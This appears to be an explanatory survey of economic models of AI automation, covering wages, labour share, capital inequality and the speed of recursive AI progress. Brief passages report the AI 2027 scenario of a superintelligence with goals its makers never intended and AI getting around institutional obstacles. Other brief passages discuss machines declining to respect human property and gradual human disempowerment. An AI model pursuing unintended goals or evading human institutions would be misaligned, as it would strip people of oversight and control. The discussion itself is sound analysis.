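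In the case of incomplete automation, machines do 97% of the tasks but people receive all the income. This is because machine work becomes so abundant that its price approaches zero, and firms spend their money on the 3% that only people can do. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, an estimate based largely on introspection. If machines become able to do the last 3% as well, labour's share of income falls to zero instead.

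At the historical pace, nobody could tell from growth figures for about 75 years which of the three cases the economy was heading for. The gains in that period are small. In Jones's slides from May 2026, income per person in 2060 is 15% higher than under constant growth. At the computer industry's pace, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, and in the March paper income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real income can't be infinite. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay points out on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) that AI won't create more land or natural resources, which the model leaves out.

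Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect something in between, which is a very wide range. Jones doesn't treat the slow end as settled. Jones also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which includes both a modest and an extreme scenario for the years to 2030.

### Why more intelligence might add less and less

An AI far more capable than people might find a way around bottlenecks, which makes it a hard case for any argument that relies on them. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that such an AI would run into diminishing returns. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work can be done remotely, and a physical sector, whose work requires a person or machine to be present. Physical work in this sense can require years of study, as it does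 for surgeons, classroom teachers and lawyers arguing in court.

They think that physical work changes the world and intelligence makes sure that it changes it in useful ways. A restaurant needs a cook as well as a recipe. A better recipe helps up to a point, but the number of meals still depends on the cook and the stove. They write output as

$$Y = \left[\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau) I^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},$$

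where $P$ is what the physical sector produces, $I$ is what the intelligence sector produces, and τ is the weight on physical production. The elasticity of substitution between the two is $1/(1-\rho)$. Nobody has measured it directly, so they borrow an estimate of 0.6 for capital and labour in US manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.67. As $I$ grows without limit, its term falls to zero and output approaches $\tau^{1/\rho}P$, which depends only on physical production. If intelligence work earned half of all income today, unlimited intelligence would raise output by a factor of about 2.8 and no further, as long as physical production stayed the same.

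On this view, an AI far above human level might add little more to output than one slightly above it. For example, a system that plans a firm's deliveries perfectly still has the same lorries as one that plans them almost perfectly. But this limit applies only while physical capacity stays fixed, and a very capable AI could design better lorries and the factories to build them.

Kording and Marinescu argue that physical capacity grows too slowly to keep up with AI. They estimate that the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. By their figures, the price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. These robot prices are reasonable evidence about robots designed by people, but weaker evidence about the robots expected under superintelligence, which would be designed by machines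 that are better engineers than people.

Their other evidence has a similar limitation, because it is compatible with saturation but doesn't test what happens well above human level. They cite research in which, among the very highest earners, cognitive ability fell slightly as earnings rose, and a study of gifted children that turned away two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. These studies cover only the narrow range of human ability. They also cite findings that each researcher's contribution to growth has been shrinking by 8% to 10% a year. Research productivity may be falling because the easy discoveries are gone, which would leave plenty of room for a more capable researcher to do better.

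### When wages rise and when they fall

As AI takes over remote work in Kording and Marinescu's model, people move into physical work, and this affects wages in two ways. Abundant intelligence makes each physical worker more useful, which raises pay. But more people compete for physical jobs, which lowers it. With their baseline numbers, the wage is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{Y}{\beta}\right)^{1.67},$$

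where β is the share of workers in physical jobs. Wages rise if output grows by a larger percentage than this share does. For example, suppose automation moves workers until the physical share goes from 30% to 33%, an increase of a tenth. If output rises by 15%, wages go up by about 8%. If output rises by only 6%, wages fall by about 6%.

In the baseline simulation, which keeps the amounts of AI and physical capital fixed, wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads. This result is an illustration rather than a forecast, although it has attracted attention as a warning that early gains may not last. Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the weights to produce this rise and fall. When they give physical production a larger weight, wages rise throughout.

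Wages can also avoid the fall if the stock of AI grows during the transition. Kording and Marinescu simulate the automation of all intelligence work over five years. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages climb quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, they climb more slowly but still do not drop. However, wages do fall at this slower pace if AI services can easily replace physical ones, as when people accept an online course in place of a classroom. But easy substitution helps workers once everyone has moved to physical work, because wages then recover and can keep growing for as long as AI does.

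Under the model's assumptions, automation can lower wages only if it raises the share of workers in physical jobs. Early research that Kording and Marinescu discuss suggests this share has stayed about the same or fallen slightly, so AI shouldn't yet be reducing average pay.

### Robots and reorganised production

Because scarce tasks pay well, firms have a strong reason to automate them next. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they collect data. When tasks are complements, automation keeps spreading, and firms direct capital disproportionately toward the tasks with the least data. Low substitutability between tasks therefore slows growth in such a model, but it does not stop any task from being automated.

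Restrepo uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that every bottleneck to growth is eventually automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out the conditions under which people would keep some of this work. If compute is limited, it is enough that some physical tasks take a very large amount of compute to automate. If compute grows without limit, at least one essential physical task must be impossible to automate with any amount of compute. The second condition is much harder to believe. Comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night is far beyond today's robots, but a task that stays difficult for decades may still be possible to automate.

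Jones and Tonetti largely accept this. They write that unless some essential tasks must always be done by people, the loop between automation and research eventually overcomes the limits set by tasks machines cannot yet do. But they expect this to take a long time. Jones, like Narayanan and Kapoor, points to the two decades that self-driving cars have taken. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on rewiring old buildings, running kindergartens and negotiating delicate deals for at least several decades. People may also keep some tasks because customers prefer a person to do them. Jones notes that chess between people is more popular than ever, even though a phone can beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

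Others think the delay will be much shorter. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it assumes automation will happen earlier than Jones considers. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts with Jones and Tonetti's, research can drive a growth explosion despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. The formula for free tasks shows convincingly that automating half of all work yields far less than automating nearly all of it, but it doesn't determine how long it will take to get from one to the other, which depends on assumptions about technology.

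Firms can also remove a weak link without automating it. Renting a film used to require a drive to a shop and a cashier. Streaming made the trip unnecessary, so the cashier's job didn't have to be automated. Past estimates of σ may understate how much production can change when AI makes redesign cheap and one scarce task becomes very expensive.

In Jones and Tonetti's model the list of tasks never changes, and a redesign counts as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Streaming would similarly be a new procedure for getting a film to a viewer. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with new kinds of goods and got many of the same predictions. Their treatment of reorganisation is consistent, but it means the rate of automation has to account for all of reorganisation's effects, and their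 estimate of that rate comes mostly from decades in which people had to think of every new procedure themselves.

Kording and Marinescu would treat the same change as a rise in the elasticity of substitution between physical and intelligence work. If it exceeds 1, returns to intelligence no longer saturate. They accept that technology could push the economy in that direction, and suggest taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services during the transition and investing in physical capital to support wages. Their main evidence that physical and intelligence work remain complements in education is that pupils did worse when schools taught remotely during the pandemic. But that was an emergency arrangement with human teachers on video, so it is weak evidence about an AI tutor designed for the purpose.

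Keeping the scarce tasks doesn't put people in charge. Some weak links involve directing work, such as deciding which hypothesis to test. Others, like the night shift with the dementia patient, are essential and well paid in the model but give the worker no say over anything else. Jones treats control as a separate problem and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Jones also warns that weak links delay AI's benefits without delaying its dangers, because progress requires improving nearly every link, while an attacker only has to break one.

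### The accounting firm

Suppose that the accounting firm's only costs are wages, that half of them go to bookkeeping and tax preparation, and that AI makes this work free. The firm still needs people to count stock in clients' warehouses, question a manager whose explanations don't add up, reassure an anxious owner and sign the audit. With σ at 0.5, it could do twice as much business without adding anyone to these jobs. If the bookkeepers and tax preparers could learn these jobs, and the firm found enough clients, it could do four times its original business.

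An accountant who can do the remaining work becomes expensive to hire. Much of the gain goes to the accountant rather than the firm's owner, because any rival firm can get the same free bookkeeping. A bookkeeper who can't learn the remaining work is in the same position as the Uber driver. The firm might then have fifteen very well-paid employees instead of thirty ordinary ones, at least until a drone can count the stock and the regulator accepts its figures.

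People still own and regulate the firm, but either people or software could make the daily decisions. Software might well plan the audits and tell the firm's best-paid employee which warehouse to visit.

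## The view that machines do the essential work and people live as owners

Jones and Tonetti expect full automation to be decades away. Other writers ask how people would live once machines did all the work the economy depends on. One answer is that people would live mainly on what they own. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive. They predict that it will probably still make most people much better off, because people also earn income from investments.

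Whether wages would collapse is disputed. In a model by Restrepo, people keep earning wages even though almost all income goes to the owners of computers.

### Why machines take over every essential task

Restrepo's model assumes that AGI arrives, which makes α, the compute needed to replicate one worker, finite for every task. It also assumes that the economy's total compute grows without limit.

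Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. If the amount of some bottleneck work stays fixed while the economy grows, the value of one more hour of it rises without limit. Restrepo suggests that bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it, and its price doesn't rise in the same way. Examples might include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics.

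Suppose machines do everything except repair power lines. As compute grows, factories and data centres multiply, but the number of line workers stays the same and their pay rises. The cost of replacing a line worker with compute is finite because α is finite. Eventually the worker's pay exceeds that cost, and firms automate the job. The same applies to every other bottleneck, so the high pay that Jones expects for weak links is temporary in this model. A pottery teacher's pay may never get that high, which is why some supplementary work can stay with people.

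Once compute does part of every bottleneck task, people and machines no longer multiply each other's output. A person who repairs power lines frees α units of compute for other uses, so for the economy, having one more worker is the same as having α more units of compute. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right),$$

where $Q$ is total compute, $A$ is the output that each unit of compute produces, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of them at whichever of their tasks is hardest to automate.

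A worker's wage is then $A c_s$, the value of the compute that would replace them. If replacing an accountant takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, and that compute produces $40,000 of output a year, the accountant earns $40,000. If accountants asked for more, firms would replace them with computers. If they earned less, firms would hire more of them to free up compute. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than their replacement cost, since otherwise firms would automate that work too.

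### How small labour's share becomes

The labour share can't exceed people's share of all the computing power in the economy, when each person counts as the compute needed to replace them:

$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{\sum_s c_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s c_s H_s}.$$

For example, five billion workers who each take 10¹⁶ operations per second to replace are equivalent to 5×10²⁵ operations per second.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Upper bound on the labour share | Total output | Wage |
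|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁵ | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5×10²⁷ | 1% | about 50 | 1 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.005% | about 10,000 | 1 |

From the top row to the bottom, output grows ten-thousandfold and nobody's wage changes. Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale keeps the wage from falling. Under this assumption, firms expand every task together, so each additional unit of compute produces as much as the one before.

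The bound describes the economy only after machines have taken over all bottleneck work. It would be 99.998% with the 10²¹ operations per second that Restrepo cites for today's computers, which is no guide to the present labour share. Machines can't yet do many of the bottleneck tasks, so the people who do them are paid for their scarcity.

Wages do rise in an extension of the model where compute also does scientific research. Better technology makes every unit of compute more productive, and workers' pay rises with it. If compute grew by 10% a year and discoveries became harder to make at the rate the model labels β = 2, output would grow by 15% a year and wages by only 5%, so the labour share would still fall to zero.

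### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith also accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but he is more hopeful about pay. Smith (2024) bases his argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* on comparative advantage, the principle that producers should do the work that requires them to give up the least, even if someone else does it better. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

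In Smith's main example, an AI doctor using a certain amount of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 an hour in electrical engineering, so using it for medicine would give up $1,000. The AI therefore does the engineering and the person sees the patient. Smith argues that cheaper compute wouldn't change this, because people have to choose where to use compute however much of it there is, and a richer society will find more valuable uses for it.

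Restrepo answers that the $2,000 won't last if AI does only engineering. The amount of engineering would grow without limit while the number of medical appointments stayed fixed, so another hour of engineering would become worth less and another appointment worth more. Eventually AI would do both jobs. This is consistent with comparative advantage. In Ricardo's example of two countries trading two goods, only one country has to specialise, and a country that is large enough makes both goods and sets their relative price. AI would be like the large country. The human doctor, who gets a fifth as much done as the compute, would earn a fifth of the cost of renting that compute.

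Smith and Restrepo therefore agree that people can keep working for positive wages as long as compute is limited. They disagree about whether those wages keep up with the economy. Smith expects the value of compute in its best use to rise indefinitely, and human pay to rise with it. In Restrepo's basic model that value levels off, and keeps rising only if technology keeps improving. Smith's argument shows that people would have useful work, but not how much it would pay.

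*On comparative advantage and AGI* makes a similar point about horses, which people still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. It argues that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one or a wage above subsistence. Smith says horses lost out because they needed urban land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. People and AI both need energy, so AI's owners could bid up its price until ordinary people couldn't afford food. In a 2026 repost, Smith stresses that good jobs are possible but not guaranteed, and calls for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

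### Whether people will pay for human service

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on the model, doubt this is true of sport, where the human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. If people want some services only from other people, labour might keep a large share of income even after machines can do everything else.

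The economist Philip Trammell makes the best case for this possibility, and then argues against it, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. It begins with a consumer whose satisfaction is

$$u = 10\,(1-e^{-K}) + (1-e^{-L}),$$

where $K$ is the amount of machine-made goods and $L$ the amount of human service. This consumer doesn't care much about human service. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human service at most one. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and at market prices, spending follows what the last unit adds. If $L$ stays at 1, labour's share of spending is about 9% when $K$ is 1, 52% when $K$ is 5, and 99% when $K$ is 10. Someone with a warehouse full of everything would rather have a concert ticket than a second warehouse.

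Trammell doubts this will happen, partly because inventors keep introducing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones to spend it on. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink accounted for more than half of US soda sales in 1940 and less than a fifth today, because rivals kept introducing new drinks.

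Human service also takes up the customer's time. Many people would choose a driverless taxi over one with a driver even if the driver worked for free, and a human-made film has to compete for the same evening with far more absorbing machine-made entertainment. Demand for some machine-made goods may also never level off. In a war or a lawsuit, each side needs more than the other, so spending can keep growing however much both already have.

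Trammell concludes that a taste for human service will probably slow the fall in the labour share without stopping it. The argument about new inventions is the strongest, but it assumes that products compete with one another. Trammell concedes that people might keep preferring the footballer Lionel Messi to anything a machine could offer. That wouldn't help most workers much, because if a few stars collected nearly all the money spent on human performance, the labour share could stay high while typical wages became a tiny part of the economy.

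### Wages that rise and then collapse

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't lose from AGI. They could always set up a zone without it and produce what they produced before, so if they choose to work outside the zone, they must earn at least as much as before. This assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, workers have to outbid AI firms for them, which is Smith's worry about data centres.

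The comparison is also with an economy that has no compute. Thompson and colleagues point out that workers already benefit from partial automation, and it isn't clear that they would gain from moving to full automation.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) show how automation could lower workers' wages. Their model ranks tasks by complexity, and machines take over increasingly complex ones. As in Kording and Marinescu's model, automation makes the remaining human work more valuable but crowds people into fewer tasks. Once there are more people than those tasks need, some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

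For example, suppose the economy has machines equivalent to ten workers for every person. When machines can do 80% of tasks, there are 12.5 units of machine work for each automated task and only 5 units of human work for each of the others, so people are still scarce. At 95%, there are about 10.5 units of machine work per automated task and 20 units of human work per remaining task, so people are no longer scarce. The change happens at ten elevenths, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with this many machines and tasks that are hard to substitute for one another, wages rise almost sevenfold by the time machines can do 83% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%, returning to where they would have been without any automation.

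Wages can fall by most of their value from the peak and still be no lower than in an economy without machines, so the collapse in wages is consistent with Restrepo's claim that workers can't lose. But someone who took out a mortgage based on the peak wage could still struggle to repay it.

Investment can prevent or reverse the fall, because adding machines makes people relatively scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of the race between automation and investment. They base the timelines of the two AGI scenarios on Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

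| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
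| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. If scarce minerals account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, because the shortage holds back investment in machines. Automated research, by contrast, raises wages.

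In the version with a long tail, laws or customs might keep machines out of the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Those wages would depend on voters and legislators continuing to want human judges.

The simulations illustrate how wages can behave, but their dates are assumptions. Thompson and colleagues think the transition might be slow because annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% around 2000 to 4% by 2018, though they accept that better algorithms can partly compensate. For now, more automation may well raise pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, the labour share is still above the level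 at which wages would be highest. This fits the rising part of Korinek and Suh's curve, so good wage growth today wouldn't rule out a collapse later.

How fast wages fall also depends on what holds automation back. In Restrepo's model, if compute is scarce, firms automate each task gradually as compute becomes available, and workers have time to move to other work. If firms have plenty of compute but are waiting for better software, a worker's last protected task can be automated as soon as the software arrives, and the wage drops at once.

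### Income follows ownership

If labour's share of income approaches zero, a person's income depends on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel use this to revive the economist Thomas Piketty's prediction that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing unless there is strong redistribution or a shock such as a war.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past. An extra hammer is of little use without an extra worker, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and workers' wages rose. But a robot that needs no worker remains useful however many other robots there are, so capital becomes a substitute for labour and its share of income rises toward 100%.

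Small differences in saving would then compound. Suppose capital earns 20% a year, and one family reinvests half of its return while another reinvests 40%. Their fortunes grow by 10% and 8% a year, so if they start equal, the first family is about six times as rich after a century. The second family's descendants couldn't catch up by working hard.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital were equally productive, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

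They expect the actual figure to be higher, because poorer households' wealth is largely in their homes, and a house in Kansas City is of little use to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more, but about 42% of Americans own none, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality might settle if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. They expect inequality to keep rising instead, because saving rates and returns will differ. Such inequality is a serious problem for the claim that most people would live well as owners, since a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

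Trammell and Patel therefore propose a high, progressive tax on capital, especially on large inheritances. The tax would have to be global, because robot factories could move anywhere. If capital earned 100% a year, an investor could have twice as much in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one after one year, by putting all new investment there. Taxing land and minerals would avoid the problem of capital moving away, but natural resources earn only about 5% of income.

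### Objections to the forecast and the tax

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, but explains that a rise to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, the share reaches 100% only if capital grows without limit. People will keep adding capital only while the return covers both depreciation and what savers require for waiting. AI hardware becomes obsolete quickly. If it loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the next machine must always return more than 33%, however many machines there already are.

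This is a good reason not to treat the endpoint as inevitable. But the 33% probably overstates the difficulty, because a computer often loses value when a better one becomes available at the same price, and anyone investing now gets more computing power for each dollar saved.

Albrecht also argues that the tax would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. Without a tax, firms keep installing machines until the last one earns 4%. With a 50% tax on capital income, the last one has to earn 8%, so firms install fewer machines, workers produce less, and wages fall. Even if a global agreement stopped capital from moving abroad, people could still spend their money instead of saving it.

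The objection is strongest during the transition, while most people still live on wages. Near the endpoint, a lower wage matters much less than a share of the tax revenue. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, where total compute is 10³⁰, a 0.1% tax on the income from compute would raise about twenty times as much as all wages combined. Preventing poverty would therefore take only a small tax, if it could be collected. Trammell and Patel want a much larger tax because they also want to spread power. In a later addition to the essay, they accept that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would be more efficient, but it would still let ownership become completely concentrated.

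### Whether ownership keeps people in charge

All of this assumes people still own the machines. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks some of their unstated premises are absurd. People would have to remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about it when AI far outmatched them, and live under governments that enforced their property rights indefinitely. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares expecting superintelligent machines to respect human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

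Mowshowitz also sees a dilemma over whether AI systems should be allowed to own property. If they are allowed to, the best investors will be AI systems investing for themselves, and they will end up with nearly everything. If they aren't, it will be hard for them to do business. The second problem is weaker, because companies already let employees and software spend shareholders' money, and an AI could trade for an owner in the same way. But the owner would have to be able to tell whether the AI was doing so faithfully.

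Trammell and Patel do defend one of the assumptions, that democracy can survive when workers are no longer needed. Some scholars think workers won the vote because industry depended on them. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which AI may spread widely, for instance by making biological weapons easier to build. They suggest that, with some imagination, societies could give people enough destructive power to demand a say, much as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit.

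In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit finds this unconvincing. He argues that biological weapons kill people, so a state that runs on machines has little to fear from them. A state that did fear them would have a reason to keep its population small and closely watched. Kulveit also expects people to lose influence over the state as machines replace its officials and soldiers, a process called gradual disempowerment. These are strong objections to relying on threats. They don't show that elections and courts must fail, but Trammell and Patel themselves warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default.

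Ownership is a claim that somebody has to enforce. A shareholder relies on a registrar to record the shares, a court to settle disputes and, ultimately, police to carry out the court's orders. If people do these jobs, or can replace the machines that do them, ownership can give people real control over the economy. Otherwise, the owners' income depends on whether the machines keep enforcing their claim.

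### The accounting firm

Under this view, software does the firm's books, counts the stock and completes each audit overnight. An accountant who stays on can still earn $40,000 if that is what the compute to replace them would cost, even when the firm's income has grown a thousandfold. A few clients may pay extra for a person who visits and explains the figures. If the law still requires a human signature, signing becomes what Korinek and Suh call a nostalgic job, paid only as long as the requirement remains.

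The owner's family lives very well on the firm's profits. The former staff live on any shares they bought while they had salaries, or on payments funded by a tax on owners. Having once been essential to the firm doesn't entitle them to any of its income.

The owner has little to do with the daily decisions and may not be able to judge the software's reasons for them. The owner can switch to a competitor's software, but would probably rely on a third AI system's advice to do so. The regulator's inspectors also need AI to read the audits.

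## The view that superintelligence comes to direct the economy

Restrepo, Trammell and Patel ask who would get the income once machines could do all human work. Other forecasters doubt that AI would stay at human level long enough for the answer to matter. AI research is one of the jobs such machines could do, and companies would put them to work on it at once. These forecasters expect superintelligence to follow within a few years or even months, and to end up making the economy's important decisions, whoever legally owns it.

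### Why human-level AI might be a brief stage

The best-known account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By mid-2027, AI agents do most of OpenBrain's research, and progress is ten times as fast as it would be without them. The agents then build an AI that is better at research than any person. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended.

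A company has to find, hire and train each additional human researcher, but once it has trained one good AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Each improvement in the software then lets it run more copies or better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI development to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that there would be no such moment, but doesn't find this reassuring, because gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

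The Project also disputes the lesson that Narayanan, Kapoor and Jones draw from self-driving cars, which took two decades to develop. It points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that the cars took so long because today's AI needs far more data than a person does, and that AI research could close or reverse that gap. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. But it does show that learning to drive on real roads doesn't inherently take twenty years.

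Slow institutions might not hold back a superintelligence for long either. The Project expects AI companies to use it to get around obstacles outside the laboratory, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that works, how fast firms and governments adopted earlier technologies is a poor guide to what happens next.

### What makes the loop fade or accelerate

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of the loop. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Economists usually write the growth rate of software quality $A$ in a form like

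$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,\frac{R}{A^{\beta}},$$

where $R$ is research effort, $k$ is a constant, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. While people do the research, $R$ depends on how many of them the company employs. Once AI does all of it, $R$ is proportional to $C \times A$, where $C$ is compute, because better software gets more research out of each computer. The growth rate is then proportional to $C A^{1-\beta}$. If β is below 1, each improvement speeds up the next one. If β is above 1, each improvement slows the next one down.

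When software quality doubles, so does the effective number of AI researchers. Progress keeps accelerating if the next doubling takes less than twice as much effort as the last, and slows if it takes more than twice as much.

Suppose software quality doubles every 12 months. If AI then takes over the research and raises research effort tenfold, the next doubling takes 1.2 months.

| | Each doubling takes 1.6 times the effort of the last | Each doubling takes 2.5 times the effort of the last |
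|---|---|---|
| First doubling after automation | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 0.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 5 days | 8.9 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.4 months | 40 months |

On the left, quality becomes infinite after six months, at which point the formula no longer describes anything real. On the right, progress is fast at first but then slows, and by the twelfth doubling the software is improving more slowly than it did before automation. But the first ten doublings, which make the software a thousand times better, take 40 months instead of the ten years they would have taken at the old pace, so a loop that fades could still take AI well past human level.

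Software is also only one part of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model a network of research sectors. They find that automating research can offset the growing difficulty of discovery, because better technology in each sector speeds up research in the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if there are increasing returns overall. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that this means each dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

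These wider loops can turn a burst into sustained acceleration. The right-hand column shows what happens if better chips and larger budgets also increase compute by half each time software quality doubles. The AI workforce then triples instead of doubling. It can do 2.5 times as much research in 83% of the time, so each doubling is quicker than the last.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The estimate is about 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and about 80% for one in which AI helps to produce more chips. Acceleration is more likely still if all three loops run together. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are probably also the slowest, because a company can test an algorithm in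 a day but needs years to build a chip factory.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth heading for infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity. The pace of growth depends heavily on how long it takes to go round the loop once. In the left-hand column the tenth doubling takes five days, which is impossible if the company needs months to train each new model. Epoch AI is concerned that researchers can't do everything in parallel. If every experiment depends on the result of the one before, a million extra researchers won't finish the series much sooner.

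### What the AI Futures Project has revised

The AI Futures Project has since accounted for training time in its own model, and now thinks very fast takeoffs are less likely. It has also moved its dates, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Its forecasts focus on the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

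The AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier in a further update in the summer of 2026. The group estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario was less accurate about politics and security. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and the leading company is better protected against hackers than the real ones are.

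Kokotajlo's favourite method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes them twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder requires a speed-up of 20 times. The gain over unaided speed (the multiple minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months if it doubles every five months. If programmers today work only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range that the research group METR measured, it takes about 33 months. The calculation is more sensitive to the doubling time. If the gain doubles every ten months, Kokotajlo's own starting point gives 42 months.

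Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, give similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to all three, and the group accepts that its existing views may have influenced its choices. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

### How much AI research AI already does

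The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite supports that caution, since it found that software releases grew far less than code did. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

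Claude does very well when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A more open-ended experiment tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale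 models.

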